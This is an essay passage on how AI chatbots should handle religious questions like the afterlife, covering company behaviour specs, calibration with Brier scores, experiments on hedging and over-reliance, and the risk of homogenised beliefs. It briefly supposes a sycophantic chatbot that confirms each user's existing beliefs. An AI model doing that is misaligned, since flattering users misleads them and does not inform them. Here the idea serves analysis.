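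OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the rules around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The Taiwanese journalist 林 reports in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (2026) that GPT should be objective by default. Users can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but GPT shouldn't adopt one just because it guesses they would like it. A family that wants a Hindu answer may therefore have to ask for one, even if ChatGPT remembers an earlier conversation about a temple visit.

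The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about helping people reflect. GPT can raise considerations a user may have overlooked, such as the chance of regretting an angry email. But it has to leave the decision to the user, even when it can guess what they will decide. For example, if GPT expects the mother to lose her belief in karma, it shouldn't talk to her as if she already had.

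Both companies allow an AI to share a view but want it to protect people's ability to reach their own. Their models don't always follow the rules. OpenAI found that compliance with its Spec rose from 72 percent for GPT-4o to 87 percent for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Both models are older than the October revision. *SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit of 16 models, found average scores of 84 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Anthropic's rules and 79 percent for GPT-4.1 on OpenAI's. These averages cover many rules, so they don't show how well the models follow the ones that matter for religion.

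Makers of religious chatbots set narrower rules. Ansari's developers forbid it to declare any one legitimate position definitively correct, and hyder.ai's makers designed it to point out where scholars disagree. A user who learns that two schools of law differ has to choose between them or ask a scholar instead of simply deferring to the chatbot. But somebody has to decide which positions are legitimate. Ansari's rule suits disagreements among Muslim scholars and wouldn't require it to present atheism as an equally legitimate answer to a question about God. The Self-Realization Fellowship, which wants AI to draw on its founder's teachings, has less need for such a rule because it follows one teacher.

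### Why nobody can score a 30 percent chance of an afterlife

If an AI does share its view, Anthropic wants it to convey as much confidence as it has and no more. Developers can train this on ordinary questions with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0:

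(p − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose it rains on 70 of 100 similar days, and a forecaster gives the same probability each morning:

| Stated chance of rain | Score on a wet day | Score on a dry day | Average over 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

A forecaster who thinks an event is 70 percent likely does best by saying 70 percent, so a model that learns to lower its average score also learns not to exaggerate or understate its confidence.

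Suppose a chatbot puts the chance of an afterlife at 30 percent. Its Brier score is 0.49 if there is an afterlife and 0.09 if there isn't. Nobody can say which, so there is no score to train the chatbot on.

A company could use people's opinions instead. Suppose it asks raters whether there is an afterlife, and 70 percent say yes. If it treats each rater's answer as an outcome, the last column of the table applies again, and the chatbot learns to say 70 percent. If the company hires different raters, of whom 30 percent believe, the chatbot learns to say 30 percent, even though the truth about the afterlife hasn't changed. In both cases, the chatbot has learned to report a poll of its raters as if it were its own judgment.

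Developers could also train a model's confidence on questions with known answers, but the family would still need a reason to think the training carries over to questions about the afterlife.

An AI's confidence is more useful when it is stated conditionally. The chatbot could say that survival after death is very unlikely if minds depend entirely on brains, and much more likely if a just God exists. The mother can then judge whether each conclusion follows, and she can see that her own answer depends on which assumption she accepts, which she couldn't see from a single figure of 30 percent.

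### Do hedges and disclaimers change how much people rely on AI?

Chatbots hedge more often in words than in numbers. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers. Impersonal doubt, as in "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. If this holds for religion, people would defer less to an AI that said "I don't know whether there is an afterlife" than to one that said "there is no consensus on the afterlife".

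*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared ordinary answers from GPT-4o with three altered versions. One added the same disclaimer about the model's limitations to every answer, one highlighted uncertain words in colour, and one gave reasoning without the final answer. The 400 participants worked on logic problems and estimated quantities from pictures. The changes reduced over-reliance but generally didn't improve appropriate reliance, because people who become warier of bad advice may also reject good advice.

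A fixed disclaimer does not indicate which answers are wrong. The researchers mention that designers could show it only when errors are especially likely, but nobody can tell when a chatbot is likely to be wrong about rebirth. The highlighting is based on the probability the model assigned to each word as it generated the text, so "reborn" can go unmarked in a sentence about Hinduism because the word is highly predictable there, whether or not anyone is ever reborn.

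In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on the wrong answers when the AI gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The participants were answering factual questions, which may be why explanations mattered more than they did in the experiments on moral advice. People might therefore defer more to a chatbot that argues well for its opinion about God than to one that merely states it, even though the argument was supposed to help them judge for themselves.

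Several conflicting answers can also make people more careful. Yoonjoo Lee and colleagues had 252 people read one or more AI-written passages answering the same question. When the passages were inconsistent, people thought less of the AI's abilities but understood the information better. Understanding improved most clearly among people who read two passages rather than three. That may be a reason to give a mourner two opposing arguments instead of a survey of the world's religions, though disagreement about a fact is different from disagreement between faiths.

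These experiments used questions with known answers. Relying less on an AI would probably also help people with questions about the afterlife, if a chatbot's bare verdict deserves as little weight as the likelihood ratios suggest. But hedging a whole reply could also make the family doubt an accurate quotation from the Gita, so it works better to hedge the particular sentence that nobody can check.

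### Is a survey of all the views neutral?

A critic could object that surveying the main views is itself a stance, because somebody has to choose which views count as main ones, their order and how much space each gets. The survey also implies that the question is open, which a devout Muslim or a convinced materialist may deny. The consortium that studies faith and AI makes the related complaint that models take a side by leaving religion out.

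Even a survey that gives every view the same space can push readers toward an answer by how it groups the views. Suppose a chatbot lists four views: Hindu rebirth, Christian resurrection, Muslim resurrection and the materialist view that death is the end. A reader with no opinion might treat them as equally likely, which makes an afterlife 75 percent likely. If the chatbot instead groups the three religions as "people who believe in an afterlife", the same reasoning gives 50 percent. If it also splits the materialists into two schools, the figure falls to 33 percent, even though the evidence hasn't changed.

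Giving each view space in proportion to its support doesn't solve the problem, because the proportions would differ depending on whether the AI counted support among the world's population, philosophers or the family's neighbours. Anthropic concedes a similar point about ethics, saying that its approach is "not fully neutral" between philosophical positions.

No survey is perfectly neutral, as the objection says, but some are much fairer than others. A Jain whose religion is missing can point out the omission, and a Christian can say whether the survey describes resurrection correctly. Nobody can correct a verdict on the afterlife in that way. The chatbot can also avoid claiming more than it needs to. "Nobody knows what happens after death" contradicts everyone who believes that God has revealed it, but most of them could accept "people have no agreed way to settle this." The chatbot can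 add that the number of views listed is no guide to which one is true.

An AI that withholds its opinion can still be biased. If it leans toward materialism, for example, that may affect which arguments it includes and how well it presents them. A user who knows its opinion can at least allow for the bias. So when someone sincerely asks what an AI thinks, it has good reason to answer and to explain that its training may have shaped the answer.

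### Would a shared adviser make people think alike?

The other main objection to an AI sharing its opinions is scale. A priest who tells his parishioners what he thinks about hell influences a few hundred people, while a popular chatbot could influence many millions. Anthropic gives this as a reason for Claude to be careful about nudging people toward its own views, and warns against "a homogenization of views".

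Whether a chatbot's opinion makes people's beliefs more alike depends on how they use it. Suppose one person thinks an afterlife is 20 percent likely, another thinks it is 80 percent likely, and a chatbot tells both of them 40 percent. If each moves a quarter of the way toward the chatbot's figure, they end up at 25 and 70 percent, so the gap shrinks from 60 points to 45. If they do this in five separate conversations, it shrinks to about 14 points, even though the chatbot told them nothing new after the first.

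People who weigh the opinion as evidence behave differently. Suppose one person thinks an afterlife is 20 percent likely, another thinks it is 80 percent likely, and both treat the chatbot's reply as having a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of it. The first person's probability rises to 33 percent and the second's to 89. Both have moved in the same direction, but they disagree about as much as before, since the second person's odds are still 16 times the first's. Hearing the same opinion again changes nothing, because neither of them counts it twice.

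So the objection applies mainly to people who give a chatbot's opinion more weight than it deserves, and the experiments on moral advice suggest that many people do. A sycophantic chatbot would keep the two people's beliefs apart by confirming the first person's doubts and the second person's faith, but it would hardly inform them better.

Disagreement is more valuable where nothing else can reveal a mistake. Encyclopedias have made people think alike about the boiling point of water, which is no cause for worry because someone with a thermometer could discover an error. But if everyone took the same wrong view of the afterlife from a chatbot, no test could expose the mistake, and few people would be left with a reason to question it.

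The other ways of answering can also make people more alike. A standard survey gives millions of people the same short list of religions, so smaller ones may get less attention. Answers from within a tradition preserve the differences between Hindus and Muslims but may make Hindus more like one another, if villagers replace their own mourning customs with whatever the chatbot describes as Hindu practice. Switching to another company's chatbot may not help much, because different models tend to give similar answers. Asking open questions carries less of this risk, since two families asked what they hope has survived can give different answers.
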